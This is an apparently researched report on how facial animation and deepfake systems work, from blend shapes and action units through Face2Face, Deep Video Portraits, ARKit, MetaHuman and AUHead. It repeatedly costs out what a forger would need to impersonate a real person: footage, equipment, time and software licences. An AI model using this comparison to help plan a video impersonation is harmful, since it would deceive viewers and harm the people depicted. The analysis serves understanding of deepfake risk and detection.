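Wētā was animating faces for a cinema screen, while a forger may need only a small, compressed clip that people watch once on a phone. Converting the errors in the table to pixels gives a rough idea of the difference. If a face 200 mm tall fills 80% of the height of a 4K film frame (2,160 pixels), one millimetre covers about 8.6 pixels. The FACS solver's average error in the first shot is then 4.5 pixels, and Animatomy's is 3.3. In a clip 360 pixels high, with the face filling a third of the height, the errors are 0.31 and 0.23 of a pixel. Compression would probably hide a difference that small.

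This calculation suggests that action units are accurate enough for the small clip, but it doesn't test whether people would believe it. Choi and colleagues did not test how viewers judged the two systems at any resolution. As indirect evidence, Ma and colleagues wrote in 2022 that face swaps worked for stunt doubles, whose faces are small in the frame and often blurred, but struggled when a face filled most of a 2K or 4K image. Those swaps used no action units, so they show only that errors matter less when a face is small.

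A wrongly timed smile can look odd even in a small picture, and Cosker, Krumhuber and Hilton found an overall advantage for captured movement over straight-line movement. Reenactment avoids part of this problem if software measures the driver's expression in every frame, because the timing then comes from a real person and nobody has to invent the transitions that Letteri complained about. But the target will usually be talking, and Wētā found FACS weakest for speech.

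Animatomy would suit a forger poorly. It lets an animator control single muscles, whole poses or the skin directly, but the target has to sit for the 80 clips in a multi-camera scanner, and specialists have to fit the skull, jaw and eyes. Choi and colleagues do not say how many hours this takes. They hope to train future rigs from one 3D scan and a large collection of the actor's film clips. Choi and Klar's 2022 patent on the method, *Generating an animation rig for use in animating a computer-generated character*, also mentions taking expressions from recordings of actors who have died. Either development would reduce the need for the person's cooperation, but neither the paper nor the patent includes a demonstration.

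## Face2Face and Deep Video Portraits: moving expressions onto filmed people

In 2016 researchers in Germany and the United States showed that a person at a webcam could control a politician's face in a YouTube clip, without the politician having to sit for a scan. *Face2Face* (Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues, 2020; first appeared in 2016) describes the first live reenactment system to work from ordinary colour video alone. Earlier systems were too slow for live use or needed depth cameras, which measure the distance to whatever they film.

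Two years later, an overlapping group published *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018), which also transferred the driver's head movements and gaze, and used a neural network to produce the entire image. Both systems describe an expression by a list of coefficients, which do the same job as the weights in a film rig.

### A general model of the face

Face2Face and Deep Video Portraits start from a 3D morphable model, a statistical model of faces in general that software can fit to a particular person, whereas a film studio builds a rig for one actor. *3D Morphable Face Models* (Egger, Smith and colleagues, 2019) surveys twenty years of such models, beginning with one that Volker Blanz and Thomas Vetter published in 1999.

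Blanz and Vetter fitted a single mesh to scans of 200 people, so that the same point marked the tip of the nose on every face. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of examples differs from its average. One component might both widen the face and make the jaw heavier. Adding the right amount of each component to the average face gives a fair likeness of someone who was not among the 200.

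With expressions added, the model is

face = a + Σ αₖgₖ + Σ δₖeₖ

where a is the average face, the gₖ are identity components and the eₖ are expression shapes. The coefficients αₖ belong to the person and stay fixed, while the δₖ change from frame to frame. The last sum is the blend-shape formula again, except that the neutral face is now an estimate and not a sculpture. A second formula of the same kind gives the colour of the skin.

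Later models used far more data. *FLAME*, for example, drew on 33,000 scans, according to *Learning Complete 3D Morphable Face Models from Images and Videos* (2020).

### Expression shapes from Digital Emily

Blanz and Vetter's components describe how people differ, so the expression shapes had to come from somewhere else. Thies and colleagues cite Digital Emily as one source of the Face2Face model and thank Oleg Alexander, who led the paper on that project, for face data. In their previous paper, *Real-time Expression Transfer for Facial Reenactment* (2015), Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues explain that they used deformation transfer to move the shapes of two existing rigs, one of them the handmade Digital Emily rig, onto Blanz and Vetter's mesh. They settled on 76 shapes as a compromise between speed and range of expression. Face2Face also has 76 shapes and cites the same sources, so it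 relied partly on work that artists had done on Emily O'Brien's face in 2008.

The second rig came from *FaceWarehouse*, a collection of ordinary people's faces. Cao, Weng and colleagues filmed 150 people aged 7 to 80 with a Kinect, an inexpensive depth camera. Each person held a neutral face and 19 expressions, such as a smile, a kiss and puffed cheeks. Many of these combined several action units. Software separated them into 46 blend shapes per person, modelled on the units in FACS.

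Action units influenced both rigs, but a coefficient in the finished systems need not correspond to a single unit. Thies and colleagues warned in 2015 that their 76 shapes "may be overcomplete", meaning that different mixtures could produce the same face. If both rigs contributed an identical smile shape, a half smile could be 0.5 of one shape or 0.25 of each.

Kim and colleagues moved further from FACS. They took blend shapes from the same two sources, ran principal component analysis on them and kept 64 components. Each component summarises variation across the whole set of shapes, so increasing one coefficient can raise the cheeks, part the lips and lower the brows together, whereas a slider for AU12 controls a single action unit.

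### Fitting the model to a video frame

The software has to work out the person's expression from a flat picture, in which everything else about the face and the scene is also unknown. It therefore estimates all of the following together:

| What the numbers describe | Face2Face | Deep Video Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the face | 80 | 80 |
| Skin colour | 80 | 80 |
| Expression | 76 | 64 |
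| Lighting | 27 | 27 |
| Position and rotation of the head | 6 | 6 |
| Direction of gaze | none | 4 |
| Total | 269 | 261 |

Face2Face also estimates the camera's optical properties, because a video filmed by someone else doesn't include them. Its 27 lighting values, nine each for red, green and blue, can represent soft light from all directions but not hard shadows.

To find the numbers, the software renders the model with its current guess, compares the picture with the real frame, and calculates how a small change in each number would alter the result. It adjusts the numbers and renders again. The quantity it tries to make as small as possible is, for Face2Face,

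E = E(pixels) + 10 × E(landmarks) + 0.000025 × E(plausibility)

The pixel term is the average colour difference between the rendered face and the real one. The landmark term measures how far points on the rendered face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, are from where a separate tracker found them on the real face. The landmark term matters most when the first guess is poor, because comparing pixels helps little if the rendered mouth lies over the real chin.

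The third term penalises faces that are unlikely given the examples used to build the model. It divides each coefficient by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A coefficient two standard deviations from the average adds 4, and one three standard deviations away adds 9. Without this term, the software could match the pixels with a grotesque face that looked right from the front. The weights of 10 and 0.000025 do not show how important the terms are, because the terms have different units.

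In a single frame, a raised lip corner may come from a slight smile or a mouth that turns up at rest, and dark pixels may come from dark skin or dim light. Face2Face reduces this ambiguity by fitting six frames together, which takes about 20 seconds. It requires the same identity in all six but lets the expression, pose and lighting vary, so if the lip corner drops in some frames, a smile becomes the better explanation. Deep Video Portraits estimates identity from the first frame only and keeps it constant.

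### Transferring the expression and finding a mouth

Once the software has fitted a face model to both people, the easiest way to transfer an expression is to copy the driver's coefficients to the target. In their 2015 system, Thies and colleagues did this after subtracting the coefficients for each person's neutral face, much as OpenFace adjusts for a person's resting face.

Face2Face uses deformation transfer, which reproduces the stretching and turning of the driver's mesh triangles on the target. Its mesh has 53,000 points, so a general version of the method would have to find 159,000 coordinates for every frame. Thies and colleagues allow only mixtures of the 76 expression shapes, which leaves 76 unknowns. The software looks for the coefficients δ that minimise

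‖Aδ − b‖²

where b holds the changes in the target's triangle edges that the driver's expression calls for, and A says how those edges respond to each coefficient. A stays the same throughout, so the software can do most of the work on it in advance. The transfer then takes about four milliseconds per frame. Nor does it need an extra rule to keep the skin smooth, because any moderate mixture of the shapes already looks like a face.

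The model is a surface with no teeth or tongue behind the lips. The 2015 system filled the gap with the same picture of teeth for everybody. Face2Face takes the inside of the mouth from the target's own video. It sorts the frames into ten groups of similar mouths and finds the group that best matches the new expression, based on the coefficients, the head's rotation, the distances between landmarks and the pattern of light and dark. Using that group's typical frame directly would make the mouth flicker, so the software looks for a frame that also resembles the previous mouth. It then warps this mouth to fit and blends it with the rendered face and the original picture.

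Face2Face keeps the eyes, the head movements and everything outside the face from the original video, so an actor driving the expressions can make a filmed politician grimace but can't make him turn away.

### How well Face2Face worked

The demonstration used a webcam and a desktop computer with an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card. It produced about 28 frames per second at 1280 by 720 pixels, with a lag of roughly three frames behind the driver. In three examples, the target footage was 286, 392 and 431 frames long, or about 10 to 14 seconds at 30 frames per second. The resulting videos were two to five times as long.

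To measure accuracy, Thies and colleagues used a person's recorded expressions to drive that same person's face, so they could compare each fake frame with a real one. Features were misplaced by an average of 0.33 pixels in the half of the video that had supplied the mouth images, and by 0.42 pixels in the other half. These errors are small, but the test did not involve fitting one person's expressions to another person's face, which is the hardest part of impersonation.

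*FaceForensics* (2018) tested whether fourteen participants could spot fakes among small still images, half of them made with Face2Face. They were right 69% of the time with uncompressed images, 62% with light compression and 50%, no better than guessing, with heavy compression. Most of the visible faults were around the chin, cheeks and nose. The study was very small, and still images cannot show jerky mouth movements. Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues later used Face2Face as one of the standard manipulations in their benchmark, *FaceForensics++* (2019), and found that trained software clearly outperformed human observers.

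Thies and colleagues list several conditions that worsened the results. Long hair and beards hid parts of the face the tracker needed. Hard shadows and shiny skin violated the method's assumption of soft light, and the 76 shapes left out wrinkles that come and go. If the target's clip was too short, or the target hardly moved, the software had too few mouth images to choose from and the result became jumpy.

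### A neural network in place of the renderer

Face2Face draws the new face with conventional computer graphics and pastes it over the old one. Turning the head would also require filling in the hair, neck and background that came into view. Deep Video Portraits, by Kim and colleagues, does this with a neural network trained on footage of one target in front of one unchanging background.

Deep Video Portraits first fitted the morphable model to every frame of the footage and rendered the fitted face. This produced thousands of pairs, each with a crude computer-generated face and the real frame it came from. The network learned to turn each rendering into its real frame, including the hair, clothes and room that the rendering lacked. Nobody had to label the data, because the real frames served as the correct outputs.

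For each frame, the network received three images. The first was the rendered face in colour. The second gave every point of the mesh its own fixed colour, which identified each part of the face. The third showed the whites of the eyes with a blue circle for each pupil, which conveyed gaze and blinking. The network also received the same three types of image for each of the ten preceding frames, which made its output steadier.

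The network was trained to match the colours of the real frame. It was also trained against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to distinguish real frames from generated ones. Matching colours alone tends to give blurred results, and training against the discriminator encourages natural-looking detail.

To make a fake, Kim and colleagues measured how the driver's expression, head position and gaze differed from a neutral frame, and applied the same changes to the target's coefficients. They rendered the target's face with the new coefficients and passed the renderings to the trained network. A user could also change the coefficients by hand in an editor that updated about nine times a second.

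About 2,000 frames, or a minute of video, were usually enough to train Deep Video Portraits, though 4,000 gave better results in a test of four training-set sizes. *State of the Art on Neural Rendering* (2020) gives 5 to 10 minutes. Training on one Titan Xp graphics card took 10 hours at 256 by 256 pixels, 42 hours at 512 by 512 and 110 hours at 1024 by 1024. Kim and colleagues made most of their examples at the smallest resolution.

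### How real the portraits looked

As with Face2Face, the first test used the same person as source and target. The network was trained on the first two-thirds of a video and tested on reproducing the rest. The average colour error was 2.88 for Vladimir Putin, 4.46 for Barack Obama and 4.76 for Theresa May, on a scale where the difference between black and white is about 442. The error was lowest in the face and higher in the upper body, which the rendering given to the network did not show. These figures measure colour, so they cannot be compared with the pixel shifts in the Face2Face test.

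Kim and colleagues also showed five-second clips to 135 people in one online study and 69 in another, and asked whether each clip looked real. In the first study, viewers accepted 50% of the small self-driven fakes and 80% of the real clips as real. They accepted fakes of Putin most often, at 65%, compared with 43% for Obama and 42% for Elizabeth II. Across both studies, viewers accepted 47% of the fakes and 80% of the real clips.

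Kim and colleagues conclude that their results "already fool about 60% of the participants". That number appears to come from dividing 47 by 80, which adjusts for the viewers' general suspicion, but viewers rated the fakes as real less than half the time. On the project's web page, they say more cautiously that artifacts still made most forgeries easy to spot.

The study also did not test the case that matters most for impersonation, a famous politician's face driven by a stranger's expressions. To keep unsuitable movements from influencing the ratings, Kim and colleagues used clips in which people drove their own faces, and others in which one speech by Obama drove another. Only the dubbing clips had a different driver, a dubbing actor whose expressions controlled the faces of two little-known actors. Viewers accepted 51% of these clips.

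The second study compared two kinds of transfer between Obama's speeches. When the system transferred only his facial expressions, viewers rated the video real 38% of the time. When it also transferred his head movements, the figure rose to 50%. Kim and colleagues suggest that this kept his head movements matched to his expressions. People nod and tilt their heads as they talk, so a system that controls only the face leaves the speaker nodding in time with a different speech. Any rig that covers only facial action units would have this problem, however accurate its shapes are.

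A system by Suwajanakorn and colleagues, which predicted Obama's mouth movements from audio, did better than either version, at 64%. It was trained on 17 hours of footage, compared with 1.3 minutes for Deep Video Portraits in that comparison, and offered no direct control over his expression.

### What the shapes saved and what the network saved

The two papers give enough detail to compare most of their requirements. The times for further clips in Deep Video Portraits are the sum of its published tracking and network times for 900 frames, excluding the quick rendering step between them.

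| | Face2Face | Deep Video Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of the target | about 10 to 14 seconds in three examples | about 1 minute, with a fixed background |
| Equipment | webcam, desktop with one graphics card | video of the driver, computer with one graphics card |
| People | a driver | a driver |
| Set-up | about 20 seconds to estimate identity | 10 hours at 256 pixels square, 42 at 512 |
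| A further 30-second clip | 30 seconds, live | about 5 minutes at 256 pixels, 7 at 512 |
| Control | expression | expression, head movement, gaze, blinking |

Digital Emily's set-up took about 74 person-days, before any animation. The borrowed expression shapes removed nearly all of this work for each new target. The target didn't need to perform a smile for a scanner, because the model already contained smiles that the software could fit to almost any face. Fitting the same model to the driver and the target gave both faces the same controls, so the driver could replace the animators. The shapes also made the calculation small enough to run live.

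The methods still depended on material from artists at Image Metrics, the 150 people in FaceWarehouse and the 200 people Blanz and Vetter scanned, but it had to be supplied only once, and researchers could reuse it for anyone, even for a single clip. Thies and Kim also belonged to specialist research groups that wrote their own software, which the table doesn't include. When Thies, Zollhöfer and colleagues (2019) republished *Face2Face* in a computing magazine, they called it accessible to non-experts, which is true of operating the finished system. They also pointed out that a forger would need a voice impersonator or a synthetic voice.

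In Deep Video Portraits, Kim and colleagues replaced the months of rendering and compositing that Digital Emily had needed with hours of computer time. Their network learned what the target's skin, teeth and hair looked like in the original light, so nobody had to photograph the skin under polarised lamps or cut round the edges of the face. Nor did anyone have to search the target's footage for a matching mouth, as Face2Face did. But a forger who wanted the same target in a different room would have to train another network.

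The network may have needed so little footage partly because it started from a rendering of the fitted face. Kim and colleagues say that within the face it had to learn only the difference between the rendering and a real image. Suwajanakorn's system used 17 hours of footage, which fits this explanation, but the two systems differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

It is harder to credit action units themselves. Kim and colleagues reported expression transfer similar in quality to Face2Face's, even though they had mixed the FACS-based shapes into components with no anatomical names. Both systems copied coefficients from a driver's face, which doesn't require the components to have names. The shapes did have to cover the range of human expressions, and FACS had helped their makers do that. Neither paper tested shapes made without FACS, and later systems dropped explicit coefficients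 altogether.

Deep Video Portraits still failed when the driver did something the target had not done in the training footage. Large head turns and extreme expressions produced visible faults, mostly outside the face. For one Obama clip, Kim and colleagues halved the driver's head movements because they exceeded those in the target video. The user could not control the hair or torso, which the network filled in to suit the position of the head. Individual teeth were too small to stay consistent between frames at the resolutions Kim and colleagues could feasibly train.

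## ARKit and MetaHuman: face capture on a phone and ready-made digital heads

Face2Face and Deep Video Portraits ran on research groups' own software. Apple and Epic Games have since put similar abilities into consumer products. Since 2017, apps on compatible iPhones have been able to use ARKit, Apple's augmented-reality toolkit, to read a user's expression as a list of blend-shape weights. Epic has offered ready-made digital heads, called MetaHumans, since 2021.

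### Tracking a face without a training session

In 2013, real-time face tracking with a depth camera usually began with the user holding a series of set expressions for the software to scan. In *Online Modeling For Realtime Facial Animation*, Bouaziz, Wang and Pauly showed how to skip this step. Their system used a colour image and a depth map from a Kinect or similar sensor. The face took up only about 160 by 160 pixels.

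The user first showed the camera a neutral face. The software fitted Blanz and Vetter's statistical model to it, then used deformation transfer to add 34 expression shapes that an artist had modelled on a template face. As the user talked and grimaced, the software alternated between estimating the weights with the shapes fixed and adjusting the shapes to suit the user with the weights fixed. Tracking typically became accurate within a second, and the system ran at 25 frames per second on a laptop.

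Different mixtures of shapes can produce the same face, so Bouaziz and colleagues also added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. Suppose 0.5 of a smile shape looks the same as 0.3 each of two other shapes. The sums are 0.5 and 0.6, so the software selects the single smile shape. A penalty on the squares of the weights would have favoured the pair, because 0.09 + 0.09 is less than 0.25. Using few shapes gives weights that are closer to those a human animator would choose and that transfer better to another character.

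The accuracy was comparable to that of Faceshift Studio, a commercial program that needed 11 scans of the user and some manual work. Apple confirmed in November 2015 that it had bought Faceshift, according to MacRumors' *Confirmed* (2015). It had also bought PrimeSense, the company behind the original Kinect's sensor, according to UploadVR's *Here's Why Apple Acquired Faceshift*. It is reasonable to infer that ARKit's face tracking descends from these purchases, but Apple declined to discuss its plans for Faceshift.

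### Apple's 52 coefficients

Apple's developer documentation for *ARFaceAnchor.BlendShapeLocation* lists 52 facial movements: 14 for the eyes, 27 for the mouth and jaw, ten for the brows, cheeks and nose, and one for sticking out the tongue. Each has a value from 0 (neutral) to 1 (maximum movement), which a developer can use directly as a weight on a character that has matching shapes. A simple cartoon character might need only jawOpen and a blink for each eye.

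Apple's page doesn't mention FACS, but the list looks much like a set of action units. Unity's *Enum ARKitBlendShapeLocation*, the equivalent page for a rival games engine, calls them "face action units". But the definitions don't match exactly. AU4 draws the brows down and together, whereas browDownLeft and browDownRight only lower the outer brows. FACS coders can record a movement on one side of the face, and most of Apple's coefficients also come in left and right versions. But browInnerUp covers both inner brows, so it can't be used to detect whether somebody has raised only one.

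An ARKit coefficient of 1 does not correspond to an E in FACS, which is the strongest movement the person being scored can make. Apple does not specify whose maximum a 1 represents.

Turrisi, Iacono Isidoro and colleagues (2026), in *Blendshape features meet action units*, asked ten clinical psychologists and psychotherapists to match 52 coefficients to action units. The coefficients came from MediaPipe, free Google software that estimates Apple-style values from ordinary video. Working alone, the experts agreed unanimously on 61% of the coefficients. After a discussion, they agreed unanimously on 88%. The resulting table covers 34 action units, but many matches depend on information that a single coefficient doesn't contain:

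| Coefficient | Action unit | What decides the match |
|---|---|---|
| mouthSmileLeft with mouthSmileRight | AU12 | both sides must move; one alone is a one-sided AU12 |
| jawOpen | AU26 or AU27 | how far the jaw opens |
| eyeBlinkLeft with eyeBlinkRight | AU43 or AU45 | how long the eyes stay closed |
| cheekPuff | AU33 or AU34 | whether air escapes through the lips |
| mouthShrugUpper | none agreed | only five of the ten experts concurred |

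The experts never fully agreed on the main match for some coefficients, all of them in the mouth region, which matters most for speech. They also worked from definitions and still pictures. Turrisi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the table on real faces scored by certified FACS coders.

Measurement adds further error. In a test on 511 samples that Turrisi and colleagues cite, MediaPipe's values differed from the true ones by 0.199 on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about the difference between a smile at 0.5 and one at 0.7, though they regard it as high correspondence. The figure doesn't apply to Apple's tracker, which can also use a depth camera.

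For animation, a shared list of facial shapes may matter more than anatomical accuracy. Any tracker that produces values for Apple's 52 shapes can animate a character that has them, and some neural image generators also accept those values. But the industry has not settled on one list. Meta's face tracking for virtual-reality headsets uses 70 expressions, which Meta describes as FACS expressions.

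### A head that arrives with its rig

MetaHuman is part of Unreal Engine, Epic's software for making games and, increasingly, film and television. Thacker (2025) describes three components. MetaHuman Creator lets a user blend preset faces, adjust the proportions and choose hair and clothing. Mesh to MetaHuman fits the standard head to a 3D scan or model the user supplies. MetaHuman Animator animates the head by tracking a performance.

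MetaHuman users don't have to build any facial controls. *Leveraging Deepfakes to Close the Domain Gap between Real and Synthetic Images* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the rig then had 167 controls, 253 shapes and 683 correctives on a mesh of about 24,000 points. That makes it comparable to Gollum's rig, at least in number of shapes. Every MetaHuman shares the same mesh layout, so Epic Games could build the rig once and adapt it to each new head. Epic advertises that users who start from a preset can make a photoreal character "in minutes".

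Presets are of little use for recreating a particular person. In a thread on Epic's forum called *Real likenesses*, a user who had tried to recreate celebrities in an early version said the results reached about 70% of the likeness, which was not enough to make the person recognisable. The user found the controls for the nose and eyes too limited, along with the choice of hair and eyebrows. This is one user's impression, but when Epic made it possible to match a real person with Mesh to MetaHuman, fxguide also called the earlier inability to do so a huge limitation.

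MetaHuman 5.8, the current version, came out with Unreal Engine 5.8 in June 2026. It converts a mesh of a head, a body or both into a rigged character, however the mesh's points are arranged. Epic Games' *MetaHuman 5.8 is now available* suggests using meshes from scans, other 3D software or AI model generators such as Meshy and Tripo. Other companies sell or share tools that help with the conversion. *MetaWrap* (Beier, 2026) describes an add-on that transfers scans, AI-made meshes and their textures from the free 3D program Blender into MetaHuman.

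A MetaHuman can only be as good a likeness as the mesh it is made from. If an AI generator estimated the far side of a person's nose from one photograph, the MetaHuman will reproduce that estimate.

### Driving the head with a phone or webcam

Epic first connected iPhones to Unreal Engine with an app called Live Link Face. Mayeda explains in *New Live Link Face iOS app now available for real-time facial capture* that the app used ARKit and the phone's front depth camera to track a performer, then sent the resulting values over a network to a character in the engine. The performer could see the character respond at once.

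Epic later dropped the requirement for a depth camera. In 2025 it added real-time capture from ordinary cameras, including those on some Android phones, according to GamesBeat's *Epic Games’ MetaHuman creation tool launches out of early access*. The tracking reaches 60 frames per second on the best phones. Users can also record video and process it later on a computer. Version 5.8 uses this method to capture a performer's whole body from one camera, a feature Epic still labels experimental.

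Version 5.8 can also animate a face live from sound alone. The software adds recorded blinks from a library at a natural rate, and chooses an emotion based on the voice if the user hasn't specified one. If someone used this to imitate a real person, the blinks would come from neither the target nor a driver.

### Price and licence

Epic Games' *Unreal® Engine End User License Agreement* makes the software free for individuals and companies with less than $1 million in revenue over the past 12 months, and for anybody working non-commercially. Epic also takes no royalty on rendered video, so a lone forger would pay nothing for the software. Thacker gives the price above the revenue threshold as $1,850 a year per user.

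The agreement requires users to obey the law and, before sending data to Epic's cloud features, to obtain any legally required consent from the people whose likeness the data captures. The consent rule matters because Epic's servers handle automatic rigging and create skin textures, as Digital Production's *MetaHumans Graduate* (2025) reports. But the agreement doesn't ask for proof of consent, so Epic relies on the user's word. Epic also promises to delete the data after processing, which protects users' privacy but leaves Epic with no copy to examine if someone complains later.

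Another clause forbids using MetaHuman characters to train or test AI systems. This restricts companies that want to generate training data cheaply. Read literally, it would also stop a researcher from training a deepfake detector on MetaHumans without Epic's permission.

### Making a double of a particular person

Photogrammetry, the established way to get an accurate head, works out a 3D shape from overlapping photographs taken from different angles. It can use ordinary cameras and doesn't need the polarised lamps of a light stage. For a highly realistic character, Meta advises developers to use accurate photogrammetry to produce each of its 70 expressions, or a smaller set of 15 mouth shapes for speech. A forger's target will not pose for these, but a single scan of a neutral face is less demanding. A generic rig can then supply the expressions, though it won't reproduce the way the target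 smiles.

Lin and colleagues at Stanford University and Epic found a way to use existing video instead. They started with a rough 3D head, which another program had estimated from a single picture, and rendered it from 200 angles. Their software selected 200 to 300 frames from footage of the real person, choosing those with head positions and expressions similar to the renders. They then trained a face-swap network on both sets of pictures.

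The network had one encoder, which compressed any face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders. One decoder learned to turn those numbers into the crude digital head, and the other into the real person. Lin and colleagues put a rendering of the digital head through the encoder and the real person's decoder, which produced a lifelike face in the same position as the rendering. They knew which point of the 3D head lay behind each pixel of the rendering, so they could copy the colours from the lifelike picture onto the head. Twenty such pictures covered the face. For the rest of the head, they used the closest matching frames from the footage.

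The inputs ranged from 20 seconds of handheld phone video to five minutes of celebrity interviews from YouTube, and nobody had to sit for a scan. Training took less than an hour on one graphics card, and the software produced each skin texture within an hour of receiving the video. Lin and colleagues then fitted the MetaHuman rig to the heads and could animate them.

The team also used a network in the opposite direction, to turn real frames into simple renderings. This let them find the rig's weights for a filmed performance without manual help, at 10 to 30 seconds per frame. At that rate, a 30-second clip at 30 frames per second would take 2.5 to 7.5 hours on one machine, though several machines could share the frames.

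Unlike Digital Emily's textures, these did not separate the skin's colour from its shine, so the head could not respond properly to new lighting. The network worked at only 384 by 384 pixels, which Lin and colleagues consider the method's biggest limitation. A forger who only wanted a face swap would not need the rig, because the network had already produced lifelike pictures of the target before anybody made a texture from them.

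Gaussian splatting avoids the separate skin texture. It represents a head as a cloud of soft, partly transparent blobs, each densest at its centre and fading outwards along a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve. To draw a picture, the computer projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back:

pixel colour = Σ cᵢαᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has a brightness of 200 and an opacity of 0.6, and the one behind it has a brightness of 100 and an opacity of 0.5, the pixel's brightness against a black background is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 140. During training, the computer compares its pictures with real frames and adjusts the position, size, colour and opacity of the blobs. Loose hair is hard to model as a surface, but it can be represented with more blobs.

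To make the head move, researchers often attach the blobs to the mesh of a 3D morphable model. The expression coefficients move the mesh and the blobs move with it, so blend shapes can still control the head even when they no longer provide its visible surface.

### Three costs that fell at different rates

A forger using these tools would need a driver's performance, a rig and a likeness of the target. The last column of the table combines Mesh to MetaHuman with the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

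| | Capturing a driver | Obtaining a generic rig | Matching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material from the target | none | none | a scan or other 3D model, or 20 seconds to 5 minutes of video |
| Equipment | phone or webcam, computer | computer, internet connection | computer with one graphics card |
| People and skill | one performer | one user | one user for a ready mesh; specialists for the research method |
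| Time | live, or processed afterwards | minutes, by Epic's account | under an hour for a skin texture |
| Control | face, and body since 2026 | 167 facial controls in 2022 | depends on the rig |

A rough comparison with Digital Emily shows how much time these tools save. Her 90-second clip took about 160 working hours to animate, about 6,400 times as long as capturing the same performance live. Her rig took about 500 hours, about 3,000 times as long as obtaining a MetaHuman, if that takes a user ten minutes. Scanning O'Brien and processing the scans took about 85 hours of labour. The video method takes up to an hour of computing, roughly 85 times less, but copies the skin less well.

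These ratios overstate the new tools' advantage, because a live recording lacks the corrections that Emily's animators made, and the MetaHuman figure leaves out Epic's own work on the rig. Still, the driver and the rig now take far less work than the likeness, and they are the parts in which action units and blend shapes help most.

The ratios also exclude rendering and compositing. Unreal Engine renders a MetaHuman in real time, so the user doesn't wait for each frame, but still has to make the skin, hair and lighting pass for camera footage. Placing the head on a filmed body requires the same tracking and light-matching that Emily needed. A forger who generates the whole scene avoids that work but must also make the room convincing.

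## From GANimation to AUHead: image generators controlled by action units

Making a MetaHuman of a real person requires a 3D model of that person's head. Since 2018, researchers have built neural networks that don't need one. The user supplies a photograph and a list of action-unit intensities, and the network returns the same face with a new expression. Current versions can estimate the intensities from a sound recording and return a video.

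### Expression sliders for a photograph

Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues (2018) designed *GANimation* to improve on StarGAN, a network that could give a face only the eight expressions labelled in its training pictures, such as happy or angry. Their network took a number from 0 to 1 for each action unit, so a user could ask for half a smile or combine a dropped jaw with a raised brow.

Pumarola and colleagues had no pairs of pictures showing one person with two different expressions, which would have been the obvious training data. They used 200,000 single photographs, each labelled with its action units, from EmotioNet, a collection of a million faces. The network changed the expression in each photograph to match a randomly chosen set of action unit intensities, then changed its own output back to the original set. There was no correct version of the intermediate picture to compare it with,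 but the final picture had to match the original photograph. This discouraged the network from altering other features, such as the person's nose, because they would be hard to restore.

The network also avoids repainting the whole picture. For each pixel, it produces a new colour C and a number A, between 0 and 1, that says how much of the original to keep:

new pixel = (1 − A) × C + A × original pixel

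In an invented example, a pixel has a brightness of 120 and the network outputs a new value of 180. If the pixel is on the wall behind the person, A should be 1 and the brightness stays at 120. If it is in the crease beside a smiling mouth, A might be 0.25, which gives 0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 120 = 165. The values of A for all the pixels form the attention mask, which leaves hair, glasses and background unchanged.

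Training minimised a weighted sum of four errors:

L = L(realism) + 4000 × L(expression) + 10 × L(identity) + 0.1 × L(attention)

A second network, much like the discriminator in Deep Video Portraits, supplied the first two errors. It assessed whether a picture looked real and estimated its action units. The expression error was the squared difference between the estimated and requested values. The identity error was the difference between the original photograph and its reconstruction. The attention error kept the mask A smooth and stopped it from drifting to 1 everywhere, which would make the generator return the photograph unchanged.

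GANimation could not turn the head, and it added each new expression on top of the one already in the photograph. *ICface* (Tripathy, Kannala and Rahtu, 2019) addressed both problems with two networks. The first turned the photograph into a front view with a neutral expression, and the second applied 17 action units and three head angles. OpenFace could measure these values from a driver's video, or a user could set them by hand. A user could also take the head movement from one video and the expression from another.

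Tripathy and colleagues trained ICface on pairs of frames from the same interview clip. They gave it one frame as an image and only 20 numbers describing the other, then compared its output with the real second frame. They expected the 20 numbers to carry little of the driver's identity. X2Face, a rival system that had learned its own motion code, sometimes transferred the driver's face shape to the result. ICface also scored better on two automatic measures of image damage (25.0 against 28.9, and 33.1 against 39.5, where lower is better), although X2Face had three photographs of the target and ICface had one.

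The pictures were only 128 pixels square, and speech was a weak point. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Talking Head Models With Adjacent Frame Prior* that editing expressions with action units, as in ICface, often disrupts the mouth's shape so that the lips no longer fit the words. Wētā's Joe Letteri had made a similar complaint about FACS and dialogue. The systems from 2025 and 2026 described below use the soundtrack to guide the mouth.

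### Predicting action units from a voice

*AUHead* (Lyu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) generates a talking face from one portrait and a recording of speech. Other generators can already match the lips well, but Lyu and colleagues found the expressions often flat, so they added action units to two of these generators, Hallo and MEMO.

Both are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start with pure noise and remove it in steps, guided by other inputs, in this case the portrait and the sound.

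AUHead's 24 action units come from FEAFA, a collection of coded face videos whose makers redefined the units for animation. Seven movements have separate left and right controls, and every intensity runs from 0 to 1, much like a blend-shape weight. The numbering differs from that of FACS, so AU1 closes the left eye instead of raising the inner brows. The list has no cheek raiser, so it cannot distinguish a smile that lifts the cheeks (6+12 in FACS) from one that doesn't.

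Lyu and colleagues retrained Qwen-Audio-Chat, a language model that takes in sound and produces text, to get these numbers from speech. The retrained model writes the action units as text. For one sentence spoken in surprise in the training data, the correct answer began with the word "surprise", followed by unit numbers and intensities: both upper eyelids and both brows at 1.0, the jaw at 0.52, and slight movements of the lips. Writing all 24 values for every frame of a four-second video would have taken about 13,000 tokens, the fragments of text the model handles. The model therefore lists only the active units, about seven on average, and only five times a second. Software fills in the frames between, so a quick blink could be missed.

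Naming the emotion first raised the F1 score for detecting active units from 0.62 to 0.69 and reduced the average error in intensity from 0.24 to 0.21. Lyu and colleagues consider that error comparable to the disagreement between human annotators. The model named the right emotion 67% of the time. However, it learned from actors, and a voice doesn't determine how the brows move. If someone used AUHead to imitate a real person, the expressions would be plausible for the tone of voice but wouldn't reproduce the target's own.

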